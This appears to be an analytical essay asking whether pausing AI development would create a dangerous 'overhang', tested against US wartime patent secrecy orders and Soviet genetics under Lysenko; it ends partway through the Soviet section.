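# Does suppressing a research field create a dangerous backlog when the suppression ends?

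## The overhang argument and how history can test it

The overhang argument predicts that a field can make several years' progress in a short time after a restriction on research ends, because the machines and ideas it depends on may have kept improving in the meantime. Opponents of a pause in AI development rely on this prediction, and most of the writing about it concerns AI. But governments, armies and scientists have also stopped work in other fields and later let it resume. These cases include inventions that the United States kept secret during the Second World War, genetics in the Soviet Union, public-key cryptography (which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key), encryption products under export limits, nuclear weapons testing, and two areas of biology that paused over safety fears.

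An overhang is the gap between what a field does under a restriction and what it could quickly do if the restriction ended. The gap does no harm while the restriction holds, but the concern is that the field would advance dangerously fast once it ended.

### The argument step by step

The fullest statement of the overhang argument is in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a December 2023 essay by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In its scenario, every country bans progress in AI capabilities for five years and then drops the ban completely. Chip-makers keep improving their hardware during the ban. When it ends, developers can train systems with far more compute (the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI systems) than anyone had before the ban, and capabilities rise very fast until they are back on their earlier trend. Safety researchers then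 have less time to work with the most advanced systems, and society has less time to adjust to each level of capability before the next arrives. Steady growth over the same years might have been safer.

Every step of this argument can be disputed, starting with the claim that the inputs keep growing during a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post summarising a 2023 debate on pausing AI, gives the usual version, in which a pause does not slow hardware progress. AI Impacts doubts this, because AI developers are among the main buyers of the relevant chips and a ban would shrink the market that pays for better ones. An August 2023 essay, *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, argues that a pause would also hold back research spending, supporting tools and recruitment. It adds that some work has to happen in sequence, so developers might need nearly as long to do it after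 a pause as they would have without one.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that progress will jump after a restriction only if the restriction ends suddenly (or people find a way around it) and the field can return to where it would have been. The second condition is doubtful wherever people learn by doing. A very large training run will go better for a developer that did one a tenth of the size a year earlier, and developers in a frozen field get no such practice. Successful AI systems also bring in revenue, investors and talented staff, all of which contribute to further progress. The essay places the outcome somewhere between full recovery and resumption at the old pace, but leaves open where.

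The last step of the argument, from fast progress to harm, assumes that people cannot do safety work in advance because it depends on experience with the field's latest products. If they can do much of it during the stop, they may be better prepared when the jump comes than they would have been under steady growth.

### Where the term comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about "hardware overhang" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though not in connection with bans. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, he was asking how quickly a machine of roughly human intelligence might become vastly more intelligent. The change might be fast partly because the machine's owners could enlarge the project many times over just by buying more hardware, and partly because a machine able to read could absorb what humans had already written. A later summary in the same series,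 *Superintelligence 27*, adds that the more hardware has advanced by the time such a machine appears, the faster the change and the less opportunity anyone has to respond. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) still used the term in this sense, for a situation in which enough computers already exist to run many powerful AI systems when somebody writes the software.

A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* questioned why extra hardware would be sitting unused. If it is cheap and useful, developers should have bought it long before their machines reached human level. A ban would explain the unused hardware, because it stops people from using resources they would otherwise use. In this respect, the overhang argument is stronger when applied to pauses than in its original setting.

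That application became prominent in 2023. In February, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* for building very capable AI soon, partly because an early arrival would leave "less of a compute overhang" and so make the later stages slower. An open letter then called for a six-month halt to the largest AI experiments, and overhang became a standard objection to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, point out in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, that Altman went on to build dramatically more computing hardware. This is evidence against his sincerity more than against the argument. They object to the argument itself because a system that needs much of the world's computing power might soon find designs that need far less, in which case no amount of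 earlier haste would have kept the change gradual.

By then researchers were using the word in different ways. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a short post, reported these differences and advised people to define the term or drop it. AI Impacts defines it as the gap between actual capabilities and what they could be if the pause "had never been enacted, or were completely lifted". Those two conditions give the same gap only if a released field can recover everything it missed, which is the point in dispute.

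### Inputs and knowledge

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists a "compute and/or algorithm overhang" among more than a dozen ways an AI pause could go wrong. The two kinds of overhang involve different processes.

An input backlog consists of resources, such as engines or chips, that kept improving or piling up while a restriction limited their use in the field. For example, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during and after the Second World War, and nobody broke the land speed record with one until later. A knowledge backlog consists of existing results that secrecy, a ban or neglect has kept out of use. One example is an invention under a secrecy order, in which a patent office suspends the application and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. Another is a scientific theory that one country bans while laboratories abroad keep developing it.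 Better AI algorithms that nobody may try at full scale would also count.

Better inputs and unpublished knowledge should have different effects when suppression ends. Better inputs make new achievements possible, but somebody still has to do the engineering, and nobody has yet seen the result or learned its dangers. Unpublished knowledge can in principle spread in a day, but it is limited to what people had already found out, and some of them may have years of experience with it, including what goes wrong. A burst of public activity after secrecy ends may therefore come from old discoveries spreading, with no increase in the rate of new ones. A backlog of papers may also have little effect if the people who could have understood them have left the field or never trained for it.

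### A worked example

Suppose a field's performance doubles every year and is at level 1 when a restriction freezes it. The restriction lasts three years and then ends completely, with the field still at 1. Without the freeze, the field would have reached 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 by then, and 16 a year later.

If the field resumes its old rate of progress, performance reaches 2 after a year. If the field fully catches up within that year, performance reaches 16, the level it would have reached had the earlier trend never stopped. So the argument concerns the difference between performance doubling and growing 16-fold in a year, and intermediate outcomes are possible. Any progress faster than the rate before the restriction is catch-up growth, even if it doesn't close the gap. The middle case below is a field whose performance quadruples each year until it meets the old trend.

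| Years since the freeze began | Never frozen | Old rate resumes | Quadruples each year | Full catch-up in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (release) | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 6 | 64 | 8 | 64 | 64 |

Suppose that serious danger begins at level 16. If growth resumes at the old rate after the three-year freeze, the field reaches that level in year 7, three years later than it would have without the freeze, and people have a full year for each doubling. If the level quadruples each year instead, the field gets there in year 5, one year late, and each doubling takes six months. With full catch-up, it gets there in year 4, just as it would have without the freeze, but goes through four doublings in twelve months.

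The result also depends on the level at which the danger begins. If that is level 4, the unrestricted field reaches it in year 2. If the frozen field catches up fully at an even pace, it reaches level 4 halfway through the first year after the freeze ends, eighteen months later than it would have without the freeze.

### Three claims in one

People who cite overhang as an objection to a pause may mean that the pause does net harm, that it helps less than it seems to, or that it needs a particular design. Each claim requires different evidence.

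The boldest of these claims is that a pause does net harm. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* reconstructs the argument with a scale of ten capability points. A field might gain one point in each of ten periods, or stay at zero for nine periods and gain all ten in the last. Both paths reach ten points on the same date, but the smooth one gives researchers longer to study increasingly powerful systems. For this to count against a pause, the danger must begin near ten points rather than at two or seven, the rebound must deliver all ten points, and lessons from weak systems must carry over to dangerous ones. The essay accepts the last assumption for the sake of argument but still rejects the conclusion. People who think experience with advanced systems is vital often expect the final climb to be quick even without a pause, taking perhaps a couple of years. A rebound would then leave researchers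 with much less time only if developers used up the whole overhang within months, or a year at most.

The claim that a pause helps less than it seems to is much easier to defend. It requires only partial catch-up, as in the field that quadruples, where three years of restriction delay level 16 by one year. Someone can accept this claim and still think a one-year delay is worthwhile.

One can accept the claim about design without being for or against pauses in general. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, warned in *We're not ready* (2023) that a campaign for a full pause might produce only a temporary ban on large training runs, while algorithms kept improving and hardware capacity kept growing. Progress after such a ban ended, he wrote, could be far faster than it would have been without one. AI Impacts suggests gradually raising a limit on training compute, or auditing large runs for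 safety, instead of imposing a cap that ends on a set date. But governments may be unable to end a pause gradually. Nora Belrose, one of the debaters whom Astral Codex Ten summarised, expected that rivals outside the pause would start to catch up and that political pressure would then force a hurried end to it.

### What to ask of each case

History bears most directly on the rate of progress, specifically whether a field advanced faster after the restriction than before it, and whether it caught up with its old trend. A field can speed up for years and still be behind that trend. The measure of progress has to suit the field, and may be a performance record, a count of new results or the rate of follow-on invention (later inventions that build on an earlier one, which economists often measure by patent citations).

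The spread of knowledge should be measured separately, because a field can recover at its leading laboratory long before most practitioners notice. The evidence is how soon outsiders learned what insiders knew and how soon they used it. The test for safety is whether practice improved or lapsed during the stop, or failed to keep up with the new activity. A clean accident record is weak evidence of good practice, because a careless field can be lucky for a long time. New rules, tests or equipment, and signs that people used them, are stronger evidence.

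AI Impacts describes the pattern that would support the overhang argument: a clear trend, a halt, a period of much faster growth and a return to the trend. Law, war or politics should have imposed the halt, because a field that stalls on a technical problem and then solves it will show a similar pattern, which is not evidence about the effect of bans. The faster growth should also come from better inputs or released knowledge rather than, for example, a sudden rise in funding. A case that met all these conditions would show only that progress jumped after the halt. Showing net harm would also require evidence that the jump caused safety practice to fall behind.

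The strongest evidence against the argument would be a field that had a large backlog, was released suddenly and completely, and then grew no faster than before. A restriction that leaked throughout, or that the authorities relaxed over many years, is a much weaker test. The argument does not predict a jump in such cases, so the absence of one mainly supports the view that the restriction's design matters. If a field recovered quickly and its safety practice improved, that would confirm the claim about speed but count against the claim of harm.

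No case can show directly what a field would have done without its restriction. The usual substitute is to extend the earlier trend, but small errors in the assumed growth rate have large effects. In the example above, suppose that growth would have slowed from 2 times to 1.5 times a year when the freeze began. The unrestricted field would then have reached about 5 in year 4, rather than the 16 given by the old trend. A released field that reached 5 by then would have caught up fully, but a historian who extended the doubling would conclude that it had recovered less than a third of the lost ground. Wars complicate the comparison further because they change a field's funding, staff and customers while restricting it. Where a restriction covered some inventions, laboratories or countries and left similar ones alone, the unrestricted group gives a better comparison than any extended trend,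 though a worldwide halt leaves no such group.

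## Secret patents in the Second World War and their release in 1945

During the Second World War, the US patent office kept thousands of inventions secret while publishing others from the same fields. After the war, it released nearly all of the secret ones on a single day, so economists can compare them with open inventions of the same age and kind. The secrecy orders stopped inventors from disclosing their work, but research continued, much of it under military contract. The case is therefore a test of releasing a knowledge backlog, not an input backlog.

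### How the orders worked

Congress passed Public Law 700 on 1 July 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the war. The law revived a programme from the First World War and let the Commissioner of Patents issue a secrecy order if disclosure of an invention might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". At first, inventors who disobeyed could lose only their patent rights. A year later Congress added penalties of up to $10,000 in fines and two years in prison, and barred inventors from filing abroad without permission. Inventors could offer their work to the government and seek payment later if it used the invention, but they had no right of appeal.

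Daniel Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used government archives to reconstruct how secrecy orders were issued and lifted. Patent office examiners forwarded any application that seemed relevant to national defence. Staff from four war agencies then read it, and a request from any one of them was enough for a secrecy order. Lifting an order was harder because all four agencies had to agree, which took two to six months. One official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to play it safe and leave the order in force.

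The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 patent applications. The orders were heavily concentrated in a few fields. The table lists some of the most affected fields, counting only applications that eventually became patents.

| Patent class | Share made secret, 1939–45 | Highest share in any one year |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactions | 75% | 91% |
| Cryptography | 45% | 71% |
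| Radar | 38% | 61% |
| Acoustic wave devices | 30% | 56% |
| Synthetic resins and rubber | 29% | 62% |
| Hydrocarbon chemistry (including fuel production) | 26% | 52% |

Most of these fields had civilian as well as military uses, so the orders also kept commercially valuable inventions off the market.

On 30 August 1945, days before Japan's formal surrender, officials met to discuss ending the programme. The commissioner issued a General Rescinding Order, which took effect on 30 November and cancelled all outstanding secrecy orders except those an agency asked to keep. By the end of the year fewer than 800 orders remained, most of them on nuclear energy. The release did not all happen on 30 November. About 18% of the secret patents that Gross traced had issued before then, though most of those had probably come out of secrecy earlier in 1945.

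### Comparing long secrecy with short

The archives identified 8,475 secret applications, about three-quarters of the total, and 6,353 of these had become patents by 1979. Patents from the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, typically took ten to twelve years to issue. Gross left them out because officials had exempted them from the release, so his results do not cover the technology whose release would have worried people most.

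A simple comparison of secret and open patents would mislead, because the reviewers chose important inventions to keep secret. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year. Even if secrecy had halved the influence of an unusually good invention, its patent might still have been cited at least as often as the average one.

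Gross used the single release date to get around this problem. An invention put under a secrecy order soon after it was filed in July 1940 could stay secret for more than five years, while one filed in June 1945 was secret for a few months at most. He compared each year's secret patents with open patents of the same class and year, and checked whether the difference changed over the war. If secrecy does damage, secret patents from 1940 should do worse relative to open patents than those from 1945.

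The records suggest that reviewers did not become more selective over time. If they had, the secret patents of 1945 would be better inventions and the comparison would fail. Reviewers made secret about 25% of the applications they examined in 1941 and about 40% in 1945, so their standards may even have loosened. A patent's length predicts how many citations it will receive, and the length of secret patents held steady relative to that of open ones.

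As a further check, Gross used a placebo group of 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. These had also looked sensitive enough to review, so if the pattern came from the type of invention rather than from secrecy, it should appear among them too.

He first measured how long secrecy orders delayed patents. For applications from 1940, an order added about 2.5 years, roughly doubling the usual wait. The added delay fell to 2.3 years for applications from 1941, 1.3 years for those from 1942 and 0.8 years for those from 1943, and it was too small to distinguish from zero for 1944 and 1945. Evaluation that did not lead to an order caused no comparable delay.

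### Words and products after the release

To see how quickly the secret knowledge spread, Gross collected 1,143 word stems that first appeared in a patent title between 1940 and 1945. Nearly 100 of them came from secret patents. He then counted how often the stems appeared each year in the full text of other patents and in books that Google has scanned.

Until 1945, the use of words from secret patents had risen no more from its pre-war level than the use of other new words. In a summary of his work, Gross describes a jump in 1945 in the use of words such as "radar", "fission" and "penicillin", and their use stayed high for at least the next ten years. In the scanned books, words from secret patents gained about 0.4 uses per million words compared with the other new words, a large change given that the average new word in the sample appeared only 0.2 times per million. Words from the placebo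 group showed no such jump in books.

Secrecy orders were not the only reason these words stayed out of print. The government also classified its own research during the war, and that secrecy eased at about the same time. The atomic bombings of August 1945 would have made "fission" a common word whatever the patent office did. The first users of these words are also unlikely to have learned them from newly printed patents. Secret applications from 1943 took an average of more than four and a half years to issue, so most were still unpublished in 1945. The early jump probably came mainly from people who already knew about the inventions and could now talk about them.

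Products took longer to appear. Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer of the time, regularly published a catalogue of what it sold. Gross searched five editions for 572 chemical terms that were new to patent titles during the war, of which 45 came from secret patents. (Some had been in commercial use before they reached a patent title, which is why a few appear in the 1938 edition.)

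| Edition | Terms from secret patents (of 45) | Other terms (of 527) |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2 (4%) | 40 (8%) |
| 1944 | 0 (0%) | 50 (9%) |
| 1946 | 1 (2%) | 59 (11%) |
| 1949 | 3 (7%) | 61 (12%) |
| 1955–56 | 6 (13%) | 81 (15%) |

The terms from secret patents were almost absent in 1944 and still rare in 1946, after the release. By 1949 the difference between them and the other terms was no longer statistically significant. Sales of the secret chemicals seem to have recovered over several years, with no sign that they rose above sales of the others. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from one company and 45 terms, and part of the result disappeared when Gross allowed for small errors in the scanned text. It also does not show that customers went without, because other firms may have sold substitutes.

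### The lost generation of follow-on inventions

The overhang argument is more directly about follow-on invention, meaning the new things people made with the released knowledge. Gross measured this by counting citations, which are a patent's references to earlier, related inventions. Patent examiners added most citations in this period, so a citation shows that a later invention was closely related to an earlier one, but it doesn't prove that the later inventor had read about it.

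Long secrecy reduced citations, but only for patents whose owners had no contract with the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency that paid firms and universities for wartime research. In this group, 86% of all patents received at least one citation by 1979, but secret patents from 1940 were about 6.5 percentage points less likely than comparable patents ever to receive one. Measured against that 1940 gap, secret patents from 1943 did 8.6 points better and those from 1945 did 12.9 points better. The placebo patents showed no such improvement over the course of the war.

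The result held when Gross controlled for the length of the patent, the number of inventors and the owner's earlier record, and when he left out weapons patents. Secrecy had no measurable effect on how often firms cited their own patents, as one would expect, since a firm under a secrecy order still knew about its own invention. The effect was clearest for a patent's first one or two citations. For four or more, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether secrecy mattered, so the evidence is stronger on whether anyone took up an invention at all than on whether it became highly influential.

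A few years of secrecy may have reduced the citations a patent received over more than three decades for either of two reasons. People may never have rediscovered the secret inventions, so that whole lines of work ended, or they may have built on the inventions as usual after the release, but without the follow-on work that secrecy had prevented. To distinguish between these explanations, Gross looked at when the missing citations should have arrived. Patents from 1945 had a large advantage over those from 1940 in citations by inventions filed three years later (23 percentage points) and four years later (19 points). At five years the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant, and it had shrunk further at ten years and beyond.

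A patent filed in 1940 was still secret in its third and fourth years (1943 and 1944), but anyone could build on one filed in 1945 by the same stage (1948 and 1949). Gross concludes that there was a "lost generation" of inventions, but that the knowledge itself survived.

If inventors had rushed to catch up on the missing work after 1945, the long-secret patents should have received unusually many citations in the late 1940s or the 1950s. Gross found no significant excess at five, ten, fifteen, twenty or twenty-five years after filing. Their citation rate returned to roughly normal and stayed there, so inventors did not make up the missing work. His estimates are too imprecise, however, to rule out an excess of several percentage points.

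The patent office began to print citations only in February 1947, so the citation records miss follow-on inventions patented before then. This gap removes more early citations from the patents of 1940 than from those of 1945, but it affects open and secret patents alike, and Gross always compared the two within the same class and year. The gap may even make the damage from secrecy look smaller than it was, because open patents could attract follow-on work in the missing years while secret ones mostly could not.

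Gross also checked the result without relying on printed citations, by counting how often later patent titles used the new words. Words from secret patents filed in 1940 were used less often than other new words, while words from secret patents filed in 1943 and 1944 were not. The number of words from secret patents is small, but the pattern matches the one in the citations.

Words spread quickly while invention returned slowly because inventing takes longer than writing. Anyone who knew about radar could write about it on the day the restriction ended, but a new invention based on radar required someone to learn the subject, find money and equipment, and work on the problem for months or years. The release gave outsiders the starting point they would otherwise have had several years earlier, but not the improvements they would have made in between.

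### Why contractors fared differently

Gross found no detectable effect of longer secrecy on citations among patents owned by OSRD contractors, who held between 60% and 80% of the secret patents during the war. When he analysed all secret patents together, the effect was not statistically significant. The damage he measured was therefore limited to a minority of the secret inventions.

Contractors could ask for permission to disclose a secret invention to military suppliers, and a 1942 memorandum allowed disclosure to "reliable and responsible persons" where development or manufacture required it. NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), a summary of an earlier version of the study, gives this as a reason for the weaker effect. Follow-on work could continue among the people given access, though the inventions stayed secret from everyone else.

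Contractors could also still sell a secret invention, such as a radar component, to the military, while a firm outside the war effort could neither sell its invention openly nor count on the government to buy it. But many contractors were large companies with big research departments, such as Bell Labs and General Electric, and could more easily move staff to another project. The study can't fully separate the benefit of having a government customer from the benefit of size.

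The same division appears in what firms did after the war. Gross studied patent owners that had been active in a field before 1940 and had received at least one secrecy order there, and checked whether they still patented in that field afterwards. Raising the share of an owner's wartime applications that became secret from zero to 100% lowered its chance of patenting in the field by 27 percentage points in 1946–50, 30 points in 1951–55 and 25 points in 1956–60. The more affected owners had shown no significant tendency to leave the field before the war.

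The drops were 40, 38 and 26 points for owners without OSRD contracts, and 67, 65 and 40 points for those with fewer than 20 patents before 1940. Owners with OSRD contracts showed no significant decline. Some of the affected owners stopped patenting altogether, at least for a time, and those that had worked in only one field were the most likely to do so.

Some of these firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross thinks this is not the main explanation, because large firms are better placed to rely on trade secrets and would have responded more strongly, but small firms did instead. If he is right, the knowledge survived secrecy but fewer people remained to use it, which would help explain why there was no rebound.

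The reason the firms stayed away for fifteen years is less clear. They may have found it expensive to return after moving their staff and equipment to other work. Or they may have feared new orders, since the patent office kept its wartime powers until Congress replaced them with a peacetime law in the early 1950s. The first explanation would apply to many kinds of research pause, but the second only where a government lifts its restrictions and keeps the power to reimpose them.

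### Did the affected fields speed up?

These comparisons cannot show whether American invention as a whole grew faster after the release, because they only compare patents kept secret for a long time with those kept secret briefly, or heavily affected firms with lightly affected ones. If the release had raised the rate of invention everywhere, the increase would have appeared in both groups of each comparison.

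Gross looked at total patenting in each class. Before and during the war, patenting grew faster in the quarter of classes with the highest rates of secrecy than in classes with no secret patents. Patenting in the high-secrecy classes dropped in 1946–48, just after the release, and then resumed growth on its earlier trend. A burst of catch-up growth should have produced a rise in those years or soon after, and Gross reports none.

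This is weak evidence against a burst, because much else changed when the war ended. The government cut its research effort in 1945, which alone might explain the dip. The heavily affected fields were also the ones the military cared about most, so they are hard to compare with the rest of the economy. Research in those fields had continued throughout the war, so they may have had little backlog. Total patent applications had fallen by nearly half by 1943, but Gross attributes that to resources being diverted to the war, and secrecy orders covered too few applications to explain it.

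### Secrecy orders in peacetime

At the August 1945 meeting, officials who ran the programme had worried that a peacetime version would drive invention underground and slow technical progress, but Congress created one with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Act limited each order to a year, with renewals, and gave inventors a right of appeal. But it also let orders run without review during the national emergency that President Truman had declared in December 1950, and for six months afterwards. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), this exemption from review lasted until March 1979. The number of orders in force rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, then fell and stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for twenty years.

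A secrecy order could stay in force after the reason for it had gone. In 1963 the office imposed one on a company's patent application for radar-absorbing tiles. The Air Force declassified the tiles in 1970, partly because the technology had advanced, but the order remained until 1975 and the patent issued a year later. Compensation was rare. The House Committee on Government Operations counted 29 compensation claims to the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders that the armed services had requested.

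There has been no mass release since 1945. Agencies renew most secrecy orders year after year, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017), a research group that tracks government secrecy. Official figures in the group's *Invention Secrecy Activity* show that 6,471 orders were in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The patent office imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and lifted 40. Orders are still far rarer than in wartime. Between 2005 and 2015 the office issued about one for every 5,000 applications.

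Peacetime secrecy orders end one at a time, which allows a different kind of test. In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) studied later-lifted secrecy orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. A patent can't collect citations while it is secret, so they looked at the published patents that the secret inventions had built on. If secrecy interrupts a line of work, fewer later inventions should build on those earlier patents.

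They matched each of these earlier patents with others that had the same technology class, filing year and origin (US or foreign), and exactly as many citations up to the date of the secrecy order. The matched patents had also led to a further invention, but one that stayed open. The main comparison covered only orders that lasted more than three years, and used 505 patents on interrupted lines and 1,244 on open ones.

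While the orders were in force, the patents on interrupted lines received 1.35 fewer citations than the others, a reduction of about 41% relative to the sample average. Five years after the secret inventions were released, the total shortfall had grown to 2.48 citations, or 45%. Another statistical method, better suited to counts, gave reductions of 29% and 33%.

The years after release are the most relevant to overhang. In de Rassenfosse and colleagues' raw averages, patents on interrupted lines gained about 1.3 citations in the five years after the secret inventions appeared, against 2.5 for patents on open lines. Work on the interrupted lines was therefore still proceeding at about half the pace of work on the open ones. If a backlog of knowledge had produced catch-up growth, the interrupted lines would have gained more citations than the open ones.

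Several findings suggest that secrecy caused at least part of the loss. Orders that lasted less than a year had no significant effect, as expected if secrecy was the cause, because patents in this period normally stayed unpublished for about two years anyway. There were also fewer later patents with similar text, so the result does not depend on citations alone. The loss extended beyond defence firms that might have been avoiding the patent office. While the orders were in force, citations from firms without Defense Department research contracts fell by about 70% of their average, against less than 30% for contractors. This resembles the wartime pattern, in which firms close to the government lost less.

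De Rassenfosse and colleagues also found a clear loss among inventors more than 500 kilometres from the earlier patent's owner, but no significant loss among those closer. Nearby inventors may have had other ways to learn about the work, or may already have been working on the same problems.

The two studies' results differ somewhat on recovery. In Gross's data, the long-secret inventions returned to about the normal rate of citation, while the peacetime lines of work were still behind five years after release. The wartime release freed thousands of related inventions at once, when public interest in wartime technology was high, whereas a peacetime inventor usually comes out of secrecy alone. The peacetime study also stops at five years, so the interrupted lines may have recovered later. In both studies, the released inventions and lines of work did not make up the follow-on inventions they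 had lost.

### What officials held back

Neither study measured accidents, misuse or safety rules, so the case offers little evidence on whether safety practice kept pace with the release. The secrecy orders were not meant as safety measures. A reviewer at one of the war agencies said he had asked whether an invention was directly relevant to the war effort and whether the information could be useful to the enemy. By those criteria, an invention that was dangerous to its users but of no interest to Germany or Japan would not have been kept secret.

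When the War Department objected in August 1945 that some inventions should stay secret, the officials gave the agencies 90 days to list them, and OSRD made sure that the atomic patents remained sealed. The officials could release nearly everything else quickly because they had separated out the technology they feared most. The 1945 release is therefore a weaker test of the overhang argument than the figure of 11,200 orders might suggest, since only inventions that the military had agreed to release entered public use.

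## Soviet genetics after Lysenko

Unlike the American secrecy orders, which hid inventions but left most of the inventors at work, the Soviet ban on genetics drove geneticists out of their laboratories and classrooms from 1948. Geneticists in other countries went on publishing, so when the ban ended in the mid-1960s, Soviet biologists had a knowledge backlog of about seventeen years, most of it already in print abroad. Soviet genetics should then have surged if access to knowledge were all a released field needed.

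### What Lysenko taught and the state enforced

Trofim Lysenko was an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family who became famous for vernalization, which meant chilling the seeds of winter crops and sowing them in spring. He said that it would greatly increase yields and that the treated plants would pass the change on to their offspring. By 1935 the technique had proved impractically laborious and sometimes harmful, because fewer seeds germinated (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, 2019), and Lysenko blamed his enemies for the failure.

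Lysenko believed that organisms inherit traits their parents acquired during life, and he and his allies rejected the existence of genes. According to *Genetics in the Soviet Union* (Parisi, 1966), he held that grafting, crossing distantly related plants or changing conditions at the right stage of growth could "shatter" a plant's heredity, after which the plant would absorb new traits from its surroundings. Other scientists could seldom repeat his experiments, which lacked controls and full descriptions. But he promised new crop varieties in two or three years when geneticists were promising them in four or five, and the government was desperate for food.

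Soviet genetics had been among the best in the world. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* describes a busy exchange of researchers with the United States and Germany in the 1920s, and *The push-back against state interference in science*, a history of the resistance to Lysenko, puts the field's peak in the mid-1930s. The decline began before the 1948 ban. In 1936–38 the state shot 12 of the 52 full members of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences. Police arrested the country's leading geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in early 1943. Even so, schools and universities taught genetics, and biologists criticised Lysenko in public, until the ban.

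The ban on genetics came at a session of the agricultural academy in Moscow from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Stalin had gone over Lysenko's speech beforehand. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. In closing, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, which made his theory official doctrine and research and teaching in genetics a political offence. Three of the eight recanted at once and four did so later. The last, Joseph Rapoport, refused and took ten years to get back into science.

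### What the ban destroyed and what survived

Within weeks the minister of higher education ordered universities to dismiss anyone who had actively opposed Lysenko's followers. In the autumn of 1948 alone, 127 teachers lost their jobs, 66 of them professors. Borinskaya and colleagues quote an estimate that several thousand people in all lost their posts or rank. Moscow State University dismissed everyone in its departments of genetics and Darwinism. Officials also withdrew and destroyed textbooks, promised the Academy of Sciences' journals to Lysenko's doctrine, and had mutant strains destroyed. Geneticists trace inheritance by crossing organisms with known mutations, so a laboratory without its strains has to spend years rebuilding them before it can do much else.

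Research institutes suffered less than universities. The physicist Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's brother and president of the Academy of Sciences, endorsed Lysenko's ideas in public but called the affair "so sad and shameful" in his diary. His endorsement allowed him to carry out the purge of the Academy himself, which kept its losses down. Some plant breeders survived by mislabelling their work. Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but he credited the wheat to Lysenko's school at the 1948 session.

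Physicists gave geneticists their most important protection. Party ideologists had planned a session to condemn quantum physics and relativity, but dropped it because the country needed nuclear weapons. Physicists could therefore take risks that biologists could not. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, says that directors of physics and chemistry institutes hired geneticists under false pretences. As the nuclear arms race intensified, the government also wanted research on how radiation affects living things. Genetics laboratories opened in the Academy's physics institutes in 1956–57, and an offshoot of the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy became the Institute of Molecular Genetics, later a leading centre.

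Some laboratories could continue their work because they were useful to the armed forces, as American military contractors had been under wartime secrecy. These laboratories employed researchers but could do little for the students learning Lysenko's biology in the universities.

### A ban that ended in stages

In 1952, Stalin let a botanical journal publish an attack on Lysenko's ideas about species, and the debate spread after Stalin died in 1953. Leningrad State University took back biologists it had expelled, and one of them lectured on genetics from 1955. That year, more than 300 scientists, including the heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter to the Party leadership calling for an end to Lysenko's domination of biology. Lysenko later lost the presidency of the agricultural academy.

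The thaw then partly reversed. The new leader, Nikita Khrushchev, liked Lysenko and kept him as a personal adviser, and the authorities replaced the botanical journal's editors with Lysenko's supporters. Yet in 1957 the Academy of Sciences founded an Institute of Cytology and Genetics in the Siberian city of Novosibirsk, under the geneticist Nikolai Dubinin. Ichikawa's *Against Lysenkoites' Hegemony* notes that molecular genetics rose rapidly while Lysenko was dominant. *The Weissmanist–Morganist Strongold in Siberia*, a memoir of the institute in Science First Hand, describes a crowd of students going straight to Dubinin to ask for work. He asked what they understood of genetics and sent a few of them to laboratories at once.

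Lysenko lost his protection when Khrushchev fell in October 1964. On 4 February 1965 the president of the Academy of Sciences, Mstislav Keldysh, condemned Lysenko's monopoly in *Pravda*, the Party newspaper. Keldysh blamed the monopoly for delays in hybrid maize and for damage to medicine. A week later *Pravda* reported that the agricultural academy had a new president, Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the session of August 1948.

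### How fast the field recovered

Soviet genetics regained the outward signs of a working discipline within months of Khrushchev's fall. The first issue of a monthly journal, *Genetika*, appeared in July 1965 with a full-page portrait of Gregor Mendel, the founder of genetics. Parisi, writing in 1966, counted about 180 pages of text an issue and noted an index of foreign genetics journals. In August 1965 the government sent 85 delegates to Czechoslovakia for the centenary of Mendel's discoveries. The Academy had an Institute of General Genetics, and a bulletin that had followed Lysenko announced a change of policy. Parisi thought all this appeared to guarantee "a rapid regaining of the time lost", though he feared that Party control might again become too heavy.

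| Year | Step in the recovery |
|---|---|
| 1955 | Lectures on genetics resume at Leningrad |
| 1956–57 | Physics institutes open genetics laboratories; the Novosibirsk institute begins |
| 1963 | First genetics textbook since the 1948 session |
| 1965 | *Genetika* begins publication |
| 1972 | First Soviet laboratory for the molecular biology and genetics of microorganisms |
| 1974 | Government edict to speed up civilian biotechnology |

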